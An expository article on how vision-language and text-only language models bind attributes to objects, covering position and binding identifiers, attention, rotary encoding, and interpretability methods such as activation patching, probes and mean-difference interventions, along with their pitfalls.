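# Binding identifiers and position-based binding in vision-language models

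## The binding problem and the parts of a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. People use them to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. When a picture contains several objects, a correct answer depends on binding, which means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which object in the current input. Cognitive scientists call the difficulty of doing this the binding problem, and they studied it in human vision long before vision-language models existed. The usual starting point is a 1980 paper by Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade.

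*Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) opens with two images that illustrate the binding problem. One contains a red square and a blue circle, and the other contains a blue square and a red circle. Both images have the same features (red, blue, square and circle), so a system that kept only a list of features could not tell them apart, and it could do no better than guess the colour of the square.

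Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define binding precisely using two descriptions of a scene. The feature code has one entry per feature, set to 1 if the feature occurs anywhere in the scene and 0 otherwise. The object code has one entry per possible object, where an object is a particular combination of features. Consider one image of a red square and a blue circle, and another of a red circle and a blue square. With features ordered (red, blue, square, circle), both images have the feature code (1, 1, 1, 1). With objects ordered (red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle), their object codes are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The object code determines the feature code, but the feature code does not always determine the object code, since seven different sets of objects produce (1, 1, 1, 1). Under this definition, binding means specifying the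 object code.

The gap grows quickly as the number of objects in a scene increases. Huang and colleagues generated images with 18 objects each, using six colours and six shapes per image. On their test images, the feature code carried 7.0 bits of information and the object code carried 39.9 bits, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Someone who knew every colour and shape in such an image would therefore still lack about 33 bits of information about which colour went with which shape.

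A network could avoid the problem by giving every combination its own code, so that the code for "red square" had nothing in common with the code for "red circle". Researchers call this a conjunctive representation. It needs many more codes (64 instead of 16 for eight colours and eight shapes), and the network can't reuse what it has learned about one combination for another. In a compositional representation, the network uses the same code for red across all red things. Campbell, Rane and colleagues argued in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) that this reuse lets what a model learns about red triangles carry over to other red objects, but also makes objects interfere with each other when nothing keeps track of the bindings.

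Vision-language models seem to use a compositional code. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell et al., 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on images that each contained one coloured shape, and compared the model's internal vectors for the different shapes. Objects that shared one feature had vectors of intermediate similarity, as a compositional code predicts. The full pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional prediction and at 0.63 with the conjunctive one. Because each image contained only one object, the experiment does not show how the model handles several objects at once.

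A binding error is an answer that gives an object an attribute that belongs to another object in the same input. If the image shows a red square and a blue circle, "the square is blue" is a binding error, but "the square is green" is a different kind of mistake, since nothing in the image is green. People also make binding errors, mostly when judging a crowded display at a glance, and avoid them by attending to one object at a time. Several behavioural studies have found that vision-language models make binding errors most often when objects share features.

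### From the picture to the answer

Suppose a user gives a model the image with the red square and the blue circle and asks, "What colour is the square?" Most current models handle the request with a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, connected in sequence. *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai et al., 2024) describes a family of open-weight models from Alibaba with this design. Much of the research on binding uses the 7B model, which joins a vision encoder of 675 million parameters to a language model of 7.6 billion.

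If the image measures 224 by 224 pixels, the vision encoder cuts it into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 square patches, each 14 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The encoder mixes information between patches, so each vector comes to reflect the patch's surroundings as well as its own pixels. The projector, a small network, then merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one, in the format that the language model takes. The resulting 64 vectors are the image tokens, and each represents one region of the image. The square will normally cover several of these regions, and their tokens are its object tokens.

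A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. Qwen2-VL puts the 64 image tokens into this sequence between a start marker and an end marker, which accounts for the 66 tokens that Wang and colleagues report for an image of this size. The words of the question follow. From this point the language model, or language-model backbone, handles image and text tokens with the same machinery. Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025) point out in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding* that the two kinds of token differ in where they come from. The word "red" enters the backbone as the same vector every time, but no fixed vector stands for red in a picture, so the colour has to be somewhere in what the encoder computed for the red patches.

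Huang and colleagues measured how much binding information survives the encoder by training small networks, called probes, to read the object code from the output of DINOv2-Large, a vision encoder without a language model attached. This encoder produces one vector per patch and a single summary vector for the whole image. The best probe on the summary vector recovered 48.5% of the binding information, while a probe that could choose among the patch vectors recovered 92.2%. Vision-language models generally pass all the patch vectors to the backbone, so these results suggest that it receives most of the binding information it needs. The experiment used images of coloured shapes, and Huang and colleagues warn that a trained probe may extract information that the rest of a model cannot use.

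Inside the backbone, every position in the sequence has a running vector, the residual stream. Each of Qwen2-VL-7B's 28 layers computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for each possible next token and uses these probabilities to choose the first token of the answer. In the example, the last position holds the end of the prompt, and its vector starts with no information about the squares or colours in the picture. After 28 layers, that vector must lead to a higher probability for "red" than for "blue", so information about the colour has to move there from the image tokens.

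### How one token reads from another

Attention is the only operation in the backbone that moves information between positions, and each layer contains many attention heads that carry it out in parallel. A head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position. The query works like a search term, the key like an index entry, and the value like the record filed under that entry. To update a given position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query *q* with the key *k* of every position it may read from, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

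weight on position *j* = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*q* · *k*ₘ)

(Real models also divide the scores by a constant.) The head then averages the values with these weights, applies one more learned transformation, and adds the result to the residual stream at the query's position.

In an example of the square lookup with invented numbers, the last position has a query for "square". The keys of the four image tokens on the square each score 4 against this query, and those of the other 60 tokens score 0. The four tokens together receive about 78% of the attention weight, so the head retrieves mostly red. Suppose four of the other tokens instead score 3 each because they lie on a second object that partly matches the query, such as a small square when the question is about the large one. The intended object's share then falls to about 62%, the other object takes about 23%, and its colour mixes into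 the result. This is the simplest form of interference, and it results from reusing the same features for different objects.

The backbone also lets each position read only from itself and earlier positions. Since the image comes before the question, the vectors on the image tokens do not depend on the question. Any mark that ties together the tokens of one object must therefore already exist when the question arrives, or the later text positions must build it from what they read.

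Matching on content could be enough for two objects with nothing in common. It may not be enough when an object covers many patches, some showing plain colour and others an edge or a corner, or when the question depends on a link made in the text. Saravanan and colleagues use an example of the second case, in which the picture shows a green sphere and a red cube, the text states what "the green object" contains, and the question is what the sphere contains. No single token refers to both the sphere and its contents.

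A model could get around this by first working out which object is meant and then fetching its attribute, and there is evidence for this sequence. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, gave Qwen2-VL-7B images of three coloured squares and asked for the colour of one, specified by its position relative to another. Using activation patching (replacing an internal vector with the one from a different input and observing how the answer changes), they found that the last position carries the rank of the square in question in layers 20 to 22 and its colour from layer 23 on. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025), an earlier, single-model version of the work on position, identified heads in roughly those later layers that, at the last position, attend mostly to the image tokens of the object the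 model is about to describe.

### How position enters

Attention by itself doesn't depend on order or position, so designers have to add position information. Qwen2-VL uses rotary position encoding in both its vision encoder and its backbone, with a separate scheme for each. In the vision encoder's two-dimensional scheme, half of the numbers in each query encode a patch's horizontal position in the image, and the other half encode its vertical position (*Reading Images Like Texts*, 2025).

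Rotary encoding treats the query and the key as a series of number pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position before taking the dot product. Rotating both vectors by the same angle would leave their dot product unchanged, so only the difference between the two positions affects the score. *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the score between tokens *i* and *j* as *q*ᵢ · R(*p*ⱼ − *p*ᵢ)*k*ⱼ, where R is the rotation and *p* the position. Qwen2-VL extends *p* from one number to three, for time, height and width. A text token has the same number on all three axes, as the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains for the successor model. The tokens of one image share a time number, and their height and width numbers vary with their place in the grid. Other models number the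 image tokens row by row as if they were text, one of several practices mentioned in the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026).

As a result, two image tokens with identical content can receive different attention from the same word merely because they are in different places. Liu and colleagues compared versions of several models with and without this effect and found that it brought little benefit and sometimes did harm. Height and width information among the image tokens remained useful for tasks that require precise location. So if a model does locate objects by a position index, that index is probably stored in the token vectors and depends little on the rotation between word and patch.

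### Two proposals

Since 2025, researchers have proposed two kinds of internal label that could tie an object's attributes together. Both are binding identifiers, which are labels that the tokens of things that belong together share. These labels are content-independent, meaning they do not depend on the object's colour, shape or name.

Saravanan and colleagues propose an abstract label, adapting an idea that Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt had put forward for text-only language models in 2023. They suppose that the vector on an object's image tokens is a sum of two parts,

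*Z* = *f*(object) + *b*(*k*),

where *f* carries the content, such as "green sphere", and the binding vector *b*(*k*) records only that this is object number *k*. The words in the text that refer to the same object carry binding vectors for the same *k*. To find what the sphere contains, the model would pick the item whose label matches the label on the sphere. The number *k* need not correspond to anything in the layout of the picture.

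Assouel and colleagues propose that the label on the square's tokens is a position ID, which stands for where the square is, for instance "the left-hand one" of two. Given the words "red square" in the prompt, some attention heads would retrieve the position of a red square, others would work out the position of the object that the answer concerns, and a third group would use that position as a query to read the features found there. The label contains no colour or shape, but if the two objects trade places in the image, they also trade labels, which purely abstract labels would not have to do. These identifiers are distinct from the position numbers of the rotary encoding, which the Qwen reports also call "position IDs". Engineers assign those numbers as part of the input, whereas the model, if the proposal is right, has learned to compute the identifiers.

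Assouel and colleagues attribute binding errors to failures of the identifiers. They report that when objects in an image share colours and shapes, the model represents each object's position less clearly and gives wrong answers more often. Bad identifiers could cause these errors, but similar objects could also interfere with each other during attention, as in the invented numbers above, and spoil both the identifiers and the answer. Telling these explanations apart takes experiments that change only an identifier and check whether the answer changes with it. Most such experiments so far have used open-weight models of about 2 to 32 billion parameters and images of a few coloured shapes on a plain background.

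## How activation patching finds an identifier

Activation patching is the usual way to run such an experiment. Papers also call the technique causal tracing, causal mediation analysis or interchange intervention, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) notes in a study of how language models count letters. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a clean input and record the answer.
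2. Run it on a counterfactual input, which differs from the clean one in chosen respects, and save the vector at one layer and one token position.
3. Run the clean input again, but replace the vector at that layer and position with the saved one, and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Compare the new answer with the answers that the competing hypotheses predict.

The last step works only if the counterfactual is chosen so that the hypotheses predict different answers. Suppose the left-hand square is red in the clean image and black in the counterfactual, and both questions are about the left-hand square. A swapped vector that carried only the square's place would leave the answer red, but so would a vector that carried nothing useful. The two inputs have to differ in place as well as colour to separate these cases.

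### The last-token experiment

Cui and colleagues varied both the image and the prompt. Their images show three squares of equal size in a row or column, and the prompt is an unfinished sentence that the model completes with one token, such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". For example, if the clean image shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, the correct completion is red. The counterfactual image might show brown, grey and black squares, with a prompt about the square to the right of the grey one, so the correct completion is black.

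Cui and colleagues saved the residual stream at the last position of the counterfactual run and put it into the clean run, one layer at a time. Earlier positions can't read from the last one, so the image tokens and the rest of the prompt kept their clean values. The later layers therefore worked with one vector from the counterfactual run and everything else from the clean run. The answer depends on what that vector contained:

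| What the swapped vector carries | Predicted answer | Layers where Qwen2-VL-7B gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | Red | 0 to 19 |
| The rank of the square in question (third) | Blue, the third square in the clean image | 20 to 22 |
| The colour itself | Black | 23 to 27 |

Blue is the most informative of these answers. It is the wrong completion of the clean prompt, and the counterfactual image contains no blue, so the model can only produce it by combining something in the swapped vector with the colours of the clean image. Black must have come from the swapped vector, since the clean image has no black square.

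The vector at the last position may already hold information before layer 20, even though swapping it has no effect up to layer 19. The later layers still have access to the clean question and image, so they can recompute the clean answer and override the information from the swap. At layers 20 to 22, the vector already holds enough information to identify the square in question, and the later layers only have to look up its colour.

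Each curve in the experiment averages 100 pairs of inputs. To estimate the uncertainty, Cui and colleagues resampled the pairs 2,000 times and took the range that contained 95% of the resulting averages. An earlier version of the study used 50 pairs. Across 132 comparisons from several of their experiments, the largest effect, measured as a difference between two probabilities, changed by a median of 0.010 between the two versions. The same sequence of clean answer, rank and counterfactual answer appeared in four other models, at layers that varied with the model's depth. For example, the rank phase fell at layers 18 to 21 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-2B and at layers 22 to 25 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B.

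The result is ambiguous because the prompt always names the middle square, so the third square in a row is always the one "to the right". A vector that carried only the direction, and no rank, would also turn the answer from red to blue. Evidence from a task without direction words, discussed below, makes this explanation less likely.

The experiment also does not show where the rank comes from. For that, researchers patch the image tokens themselves.

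### Scoring a patch

The standard measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. Cui and colleagues used a softer measure, the average probability the model assigns to the predicted answer. If the predicted answer is blue and a swap raises its probability from 1% to 45% while red still has 50%, the swap counts as a failure under the standard measure but scores 45% under the softer one.

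Assouel and colleagues used a causal mediation score, which works on logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. Let *c* be the clean input, *c*\* the same input with the patch applied, *a* the clean answer and *a*\* the answer that the hypothesis predicts after the patch. If *M*(*c*)[*a*] is the logit of answer *a* on input *c*, the score is

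*s* = (*M*(*c*\*)[*a*\*] − *M*(*c*\*)[*a*]) − (*M*(*c*)[*a*\*] − *M*(*c*)[*a*])

In an example with invented logits, red has 12 and blue has 7 in the clean run, so blue trails by 5. After the patch, red has 9 and blue has 11, so blue leads by 2. The score is 2 − (−5) = 7. Subtracting the clean-run difference separates the effect of the patch from how likely each answer already was.

The score can be positive even when the model's answer doesn't change. If the patch had moved the logits only to 11 for red and 8 for blue, the score would be −3 − (−5) = 2 and the model would still answer red. The score is therefore useful for ranking components that each have a small effect. Assouel and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time, averaged the score over 50 samples per condition, and used the ranking to identify the heads that handle position identifiers.

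*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes another advantage of logits. Most patching effects add up in logits, while probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. If only two answers are possible, a patch that moves the logit difference from −5 to −3 raises the probability of the predicted answer from about 1% to 5%, while one that moves it from −1 to 1 raises the probability from 27% to 73%. Cui and colleagues plotted probabilities, so the boundaries at layers 20 and 23 may look sharper than the underlying change, but this wouldn't affect the order of the phases.

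Conclusions can also depend on how the researcher corrupts the input to build the counterfactual, and on the metric. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing either could lead to a different interpretation of the same language model. Its experiments covered text-only models of up to 6 billion parameters.

What a patching result shows also depends on which run receives the patch. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, clean activations are shown to be sufficient if inserting them into a corrupted run restores the right answer, and necessary if replacing them with corrupted ones in a clean run removes it. The blue answer in the last-token experiment is closer to evidence of sufficiency, because a rank carried by one vector is enough to redirect the answer. The experiment does not rule out other routes to the same answer.

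Assouel and colleagues tested whether chosen heads were necessary by ablating them, setting their outputs to zero while Qwen2.5-VL-32B counted coloured shapes. Accuracy fell to 0% when they ablated the 250 heads, out of 2,560, with the highest mediation scores, but stayed close to 70% when they ablated the 500 with the lowest. This shows that the high-scoring heads matter for counting, but the comparison is lenient because the lowest-scoring heads may do little in any similar task. Ablating 250 random heads from the same layers would have been a stricter test.

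### Changing one property at a time

Swapping a whole vector moves everything in it. To argue for an identifier, a researcher has to move the label alone and leave the colour, shape and everything else in place. The usual tool is a mean-difference intervention. Assouel and colleagues write it, for the output *o* of an attention head, as

*õ* = *o* + α(*d*ₜ − *d*ₒ)

where *d*ₒ is the head's average output over many inputs whose target has the original position, *d*ₜ is the average over inputs whose target has the new position, and α sets the strength of the edit.

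Averaging isolates the label if the activation is a sum of content and label, as in the formula *f*(object) + *b*(*k*) from the previous section. When both groups of inputs contain the same mix of objects, their averages have the same content part, so subtracting one average from the other leaves *b*(1) − *b*(0). If the edit then makes the model give the wrong object's colour, whatever the objects are, the vector works independently of content, which is the main property of an identifier.

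The cancellation depends on how well the groups are balanced. If the left-hand objects in the sample are red more often than the right-hand ones, the difference will include some redness. Researchers can prevent this by showing every object in every place equally often, but this doesn't remove properties that always accompany place. The left-hand object in a pair is nearer the left edge of the image, and people and models often mention it first. A vector that encoded "mentioned first" would pass many of the tests for one that encodes "on the left".

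One control is to estimate the vector in one task and use it in another. Assouel and colleagues took averages from a scene description task, where the model names the object missing from a partial description, and added them while models answered questions such as which colour is directly above a given object. Accuracy improved in all five models that had room to improve. The first task's wording can't explain the improvement, because the second task was worded differently. The control is less effective at ruling out properties that correlate with position in both tasks.

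### Reading an activation without changing it

Researchers can also use two other methods to look for information in activations without changing them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from an activation *h* by computing *W h* + *b*, with *W* and *b* learned from examples. Cui and colleagues trained one on image tokens leaving the projector, from 90 images, to predict whether each token belonged to the left, middle or right object. It was almost always right on 30 new images.

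A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is there in a simple form, but not that the model uses it, and it can mislead researchers about which property the probe found. Cui and colleagues illustrated the problem of misidentifying the property with two layouts of three squares, one shifted left and the other right, so that the last square of one layout was in the same place as the first square of the other. They trained probes on the outputs of Qwen2-VL-7B's vision encoder, with a separate probe for each of several layers. Probes trained on both layouts identified a square's rank (first, second or third) with more than 98% accuracy from layer 10 on, so rank is present in the encoder. Probes trained on only one layout scored 100% on that layout from layer 5 on but only 33% to 60% on the other, where guessing would give 33%. These probes had relied on a square's absolute place in the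 image, which only the test on the other layout revealed.

Representational similarity analysis compares the similarities between a model's activations with those a hypothesis predicts. Assouel and colleagues collected the activation at one layer and token position over many trials and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of trials. They also made two tables of predicted similarities. In the position table, a pair scores higher the closer its target objects are in the image. In the feature table, a pair scores 1 if the targets share both colour and shape, one half if they share one of these, and 0 otherwise. They then correlated the model's similarities with each table.

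In an example with invented numbers, the targets in three trials are a red square on the left, a red square on the right and a blue circle on the left. For trials 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, the similarities are 0, 1 and 0 in the position table and 1, 0 and 0 in the feature table. If the activations for the same pairs have cosine similarities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, these correlate at 0.99 with position and at −0.61 with features, so the activations at this layer mostly reflect position.

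For Qwen2-VL, this analysis showed the target's position most strongly at the last token in layers 18 to 21 and its features in layers 23 to 26. These layer ranges roughly match those Cui and colleagues found by patching, even though the task was different. The scene description prompt contains no "left" or "right", so the rank phase is harder to explain as a leftover direction word.

Like a probe, similarity analysis can't show that later layers use what it detects, and it compares only the hypotheses the researcher writes down. Assouel and colleagues paired every object with every grid position, so position and features varied separately, but other tables, such as one based on the grid's reading order, might have fitted almost as well as the position table. For these reasons, most papers on identifiers use probes and similarity analysis to decide where to look, then rely on interventions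 for the main claim.

### Tuned strengths and selected trials

Researchers often choose an intervention's settings by looking at the results. Assouel and colleagues tried a range of values for α and for the number of heads to edit, and reported the best combination, which redirected the answer in more than 79% of cases for every model and type of head. The best of many combinations tends to look better than one chosen in advance.

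The size of this effect is visible in a different experiment by Cui and colleagues. They took photographs on which Qwen2-VL-2B had wrongly judged whether one object was to the left or right of another, and added the directions that their position probes had learned to all the image tokens. As a control they added random directions. The share of errors that each intervention corrected depended heavily on how they chose the strength:

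| How the strength was chosen | Probe directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Best strength for each photograph | 58.5% | 12.3% |
| Best single strength for all 106 errors | 47.2% | 12.3% |
| Chosen on 75 errors, tested on the other 31 | 32.3% | 16.1% |

In the last row, which is the fairest comparison, the probe directions corrected 10 errors and the random directions corrected 5, a modest difference on a small sample. The result was clearer on another set, of images with three objects each, where the same procedure corrected 15 of 33 held-out errors and random directions corrected none. The random-direction control is valuable because disturbing a model that is wrong on a two-way question will sometimes make it right.

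Cui and colleagues kept a pair of inputs in their patching experiments only if the model answered both correctly. This is sensible because a swap from a run in which the model had already picked the wrong square would have no clear predicted answer. But the experiments therefore describe how the model works when it succeeds. The filter removed almost nothing for Qwen2-VL-7B, which got nearly every example in the squares task right. Pixtral-12B was right on only 55% of the squares task, and Cui and colleagues reported 50 pairs for it because they could not collect 100. A mechanism that appears in those 50 pairs may be absent or weaker in the trials they left out. To learn about binding errors, researchers have to intervene on trials that the model gets wrong.

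### States that the model never reaches by itself

The most general objection is that a patched run may not resemble any normal run of the model. If the edit pushes an activation outside its usual range, it can trigger parts of the network that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, and these may happen to produce the predicted answer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such parts hidden pathways and gives a small example in which a mean-difference intervention activates one.

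The toy network has four inputs and three units, and classifies an input as A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. Each unit outputs zero whenever its computed value is negative. The two natural A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the two natural B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ − *x*₄, which is zero or negative for all four, so none of them activates it. The mean difference from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which sets the third unit to 0.5 and leaves the other two at zero. The network now answers A, as the experimenter predicted, but only because of a unit that no natural input activates. With the second B input, the same edit works through the first unit, which natural A inputs do use. A researcher who looked only at the answers could not tell that the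 edit worked through different units in the two cases.

Grant and colleagues also repeated a mean-difference experiment by Feng and Steinhardt, whose work on text-only models is the basis for the binding-vector proposal. The edited activations were further from natural activations than natural activations are from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not make the original conclusions wrong. A shift is harmless for many claims if it lies in directions that the later layers ignore. They recommend that papers report how far their interventions move activations and test the interventions in more than one context.

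*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged language models, follows the first recommendation. Its patches moved activations by 1.5% to 3.6% of their length at an early layer and by 5.3% to 14.3% at a late one. The largest late shift was 0.60 of the normal spread between prompts, so the patched states stayed within the range the model already covers.

However, distance from the natural activations may not be a reliable warning on its own. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four text-only models of between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways had no effect on ordinary prompts, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to identify exactly which successful interventions depended on them. In one of their two tasks, choosing "he" or "she", the interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer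 to the natural activations than those that succeeded without one.

Liu and Chen had more success with a test on later layers. They restricted the later neurons to their range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. In the same four models without planted pathways, the test flagged none of the successful full swaps and at most 0.2% of the successful mean-difference interventions, which used strengths of up to 5. Assouel and colleagues used a strength of 2 in the experiments where they fixed it in advance, so the result is somewhat reassuring for work on identifiers.

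The test caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual. It covers only neurons at the final position of text-only models. Position identifiers in a vision-language model are thought to sit partly on image tokens and to act through attention, neither of which the test covers.

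## Binding identifiers in text-only language models

The binding-vector proposal for images adapts an earlier account of binding in text-only language models. In the CAPITALS task from *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), a model reads a short passage that pairs people with places. For example, the passage says that "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and that Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and the model must name the city where Bob lives. Feng and Steinhardt call the people entities and the places attributes.

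To answer "Bangkok", the model needs two facts. It learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, so its weights can store that fact. The link between Bob and Thailand exists only in this passage, so the model has to hold it in its activations. Feng and Steinhardt studied what form this link takes there. Unless noted otherwise, they used LLaMA-30B, a text-only model from Meta, on passages with two pairs.

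The hypothesis is that the model gives each pair a number, called a binding identifier. Alice and France would get 0, and Bob and Thailand would get 1, whichever names and countries filled those slots. The activations on each word would hold its content and its number, and nothing else in them would affect the answer. When the question mentions Bob, the model would find Bob's number and return the country with the same number.

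### Two predictions

If the hypothesis is right, the activations on a word should be replaceable with those from another passage, a property Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. Suppose a second passage says that Carol lives in the capital of Peru and Dan in the capital of Italy. "Peru" is the first attribute there, just as "France" is in the first passage, so both words should have the number 0. Replacing the activations on "France" with those on "Peru" should therefore make the model place Alice in Lima and leave Bob in Bangkok.

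Feng and Steinhardt replaced a word's activations at every layer at once, rather than layer by layer as in the patching described above, and left the passage's other activations unchanged. The results show where the binding information is stored, but not at which layer the model uses it. For names, they also replaced the activations on the following token, because these carried part of the binding information.

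The swaps worked as predicted. With one attribute replaced, the model gave a high probability to the new attribute when asked about the old entity, and the other pair was unaffected. With the entity replaced as well, the model answered correctly about the new entity and spread its probability about evenly when asked about the old one. This counts against a simpler design in which the word "Peru" stores the name of the person who lives there. In that design, the copied activations would carry "Carol", and a question about Alice would not lead to them.

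The second prediction is that binding does not depend on position. A model could instead link Bob to Thailand because the two words are close together, without using an identifier. Rotary encoding makes this testable because it applies position inside each attention layer and does not write it into the token's vector. Feng and Steinhardt could therefore change a word's apparent position without changing its activations. They moved the two entities step by step until they had swapped positions, and did the same with the attributes.

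The answers did not switch, as they would have if position alone had determined the binding. For entities, almost nothing changed. For attributes, there was a small, gradual trend in which any attribute moved later in the passage became more probable, whichever entity the question named. Feng and Steinhardt treat this trend as a bias and correct for it by subtracting each attribute's median score before comparing the candidates. The accuracies below include this correction, so they measure how well the activations separate the two bindings, and the model's uncorrected answers could be somewhat worse.

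Factorizability and position independence together nearly imply the numbering hypothesis. Because of factorizability, a researcher can build activations for any name with either number by taking them from a passage where that name occurs in that slot. Because of position independence, the researcher can then rearrange these activations freely. The model can then only pair Alice with France or Thailand by matching their numbers. Feng and Steinhardt present this argument as informal, and it relies on tests that used only short passages with fixed wording.

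### Adding and subtracting identifiers

So far the number could be mixed with the content in any way. Feng and Steinhardt next proposed that the two are simply added:

*Z*ᴱ = *f*ᴱ(entity) + *b*ᴱ(*k*) and *Z*ᴬ = *f*ᴬ(attribute) + *b*ᴬ(*k*)

As in the formula for images, *f* is the content part and *b*(*k*) is the binding vector for pair *k*. The entity and its attribute share the same *k*, but their binding vectors can differ, as long as later layers can match them.

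Feng and Steinhardt tested this with a mean-difference intervention. Using 500 samples with varied contents, they estimated the difference between the second and first attributes' binding vectors, Δᴬ(1) = *b*ᴬ(1) − *b*ᴬ(0). They added Δᴬ(1) to the first attribute of a new passage and subtracted it from the second, which should swap the attributes' binding identifiers without moving the countries. The same procedure on the names gives Δᴱ(1).

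Accuracy is measured against the passage as written, so a successful exchange should bring it close to zero. An edit that only damaged the activations would make the model choose randomly between two answers, with an accuracy near 50%.

| Edit to the activations | Accuracy on the first person | Accuracy on the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the identifiers of the places | 0.00 | 0.03 |
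| Exchange the identifiers of the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 |

The row with both exchanges is the most informative. Each edit alone reverses the answers, but the two together cancel out, which would be hard to explain if the edits worked by disturbing the model. The results with random vectors show that the size of the edit isn't responsible either.

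The altered bindings also affect further reasoning. In a harder task, the question listed the favourite colours of the people living in four cities, and the model had to work out which colour Elizabeth likes, knowing only that she lives in the capital of France. LLaMA-65B got 73% and 79% right for the two people. Either exchange alone lowered this to between 24% and 28%, which is about what a complete reversal would produce, since the scoring compares two candidates and the unedited model picks the wrong one about a quarter of the time. Both exchanges together restored accuracy to 71% and 77%.

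### The binding subspace

Feng and Steinhardt then asked whether other vectors could serve as identifiers. Using the smaller LLaMA-13B and passages with two pairs, they first gave both pairs the same binding vector, which reduced accuracy to chance. Then they added a new vector to each pair and checked whether the model could tell the pairs apart again. They built the new vectors by mixing varying amounts of Δ(1) and Δ(2), two differences taken from passages with three pairs.

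Many of the mixtures worked, including some between the original identifiers and some well outside them. Random vectors don't work, so the valid identifiers seem to fill a continuous region of activation space, which Feng and Steinhardt call the binding subspace. The model was reliably right when the two added vectors were far apart, but when they were close together it was right about half the time, as if the pairs had no identifiers. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that some attention heads compare binding vectors, which would explain why nearby ones are hard to tell apart, but they did not look for such heads.

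This result suggests that if identifiers have to share a limited space, the model should retrieve the wrong attribute more often when a passage contains many pairs, because neighbouring identifiers will be closer together. In an example with invented numbers, the identifiers are spread evenly along a line of length 2, and each attribute receives attention in proportion to exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance between its identifier and the one the question calls for. With two pairs, the right attribute gets 98% of the attention. With five, the right attribute gets 44% if it is at either end and only 30% if it is in the middle, with most of the rest going to its neighbours. The model should therefore mostly confuse neighbouring pairs, and make the most errors on those in the middle.

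Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found a pattern of this kind in passages with up to 20 groups of linked words. They patched the last position of the prompt with activations that pointed to a particular group. The signal was sharp for the first and last groups but spread over several neighbours for groups in the middle, where wrong answers tended to come from groups close to the intended one. They did not measure the distances between identifiers on the groups themselves, so their results are consistent with the crowding explanation but do not confirm it. The explanation also fails if a model has enough dimensions to keep its identifiers apart.

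Since a binding vector does not depend on content, two people with similar names should not have closer identifiers than two people with very different names. In images, crowding of identifiers by itself should therefore cause more errors when there are more objects, but not when objects look alike, unless similarity also interferes with how the model assigns or reads the identifiers.

### How general the identifiers are

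Feng and Steinhardt repeated the exchanges in passages with three pairs, using LLaMA and Pythia models of different sizes. Every sufficiently large model showed the effect, and it became stronger with size. In one variation of the task, they put both pairs in a single sentence, as in "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", so that sentence boundaries no longer showed which words belonged together.

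In the strictest variation, Feng and Steinhardt used binding vectors from one task in another. They erased the identifiers in CAPITALS with three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, then put back differences measured on various tasks. Differences from CAPITALS itself restored accuracy to 88%, those from passages about favourite fruits to 80%, and those from passages about coloured shapes to 71%. Differences from short biographies gave only 47%, and random vectors gave 31%. The lower accuracy for biographies is unsurprising, because their attributes were whole sentences and the method assumes a single token. The other transfers are good evidence that a model reuses one set of identifiers across topics.

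Feng and Steinhardt found an exception to this pattern in a multiple-choice task. The prompt listed two labelled options, for instance "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and then gave a film review to classify. LLaMA-30B could not do the task, so they used Tulu-13B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They copied activations from a second prompt that had the same options in the same order but with the labels exchanged. Copying only the activations on the last token of "Negative" and the space after it almost completely changed which label the model chose. These activations would have been the same in both prompts if they held only the option and its binding identifier, so they must have stored the label itself. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding.

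### Reading bindings out of a model

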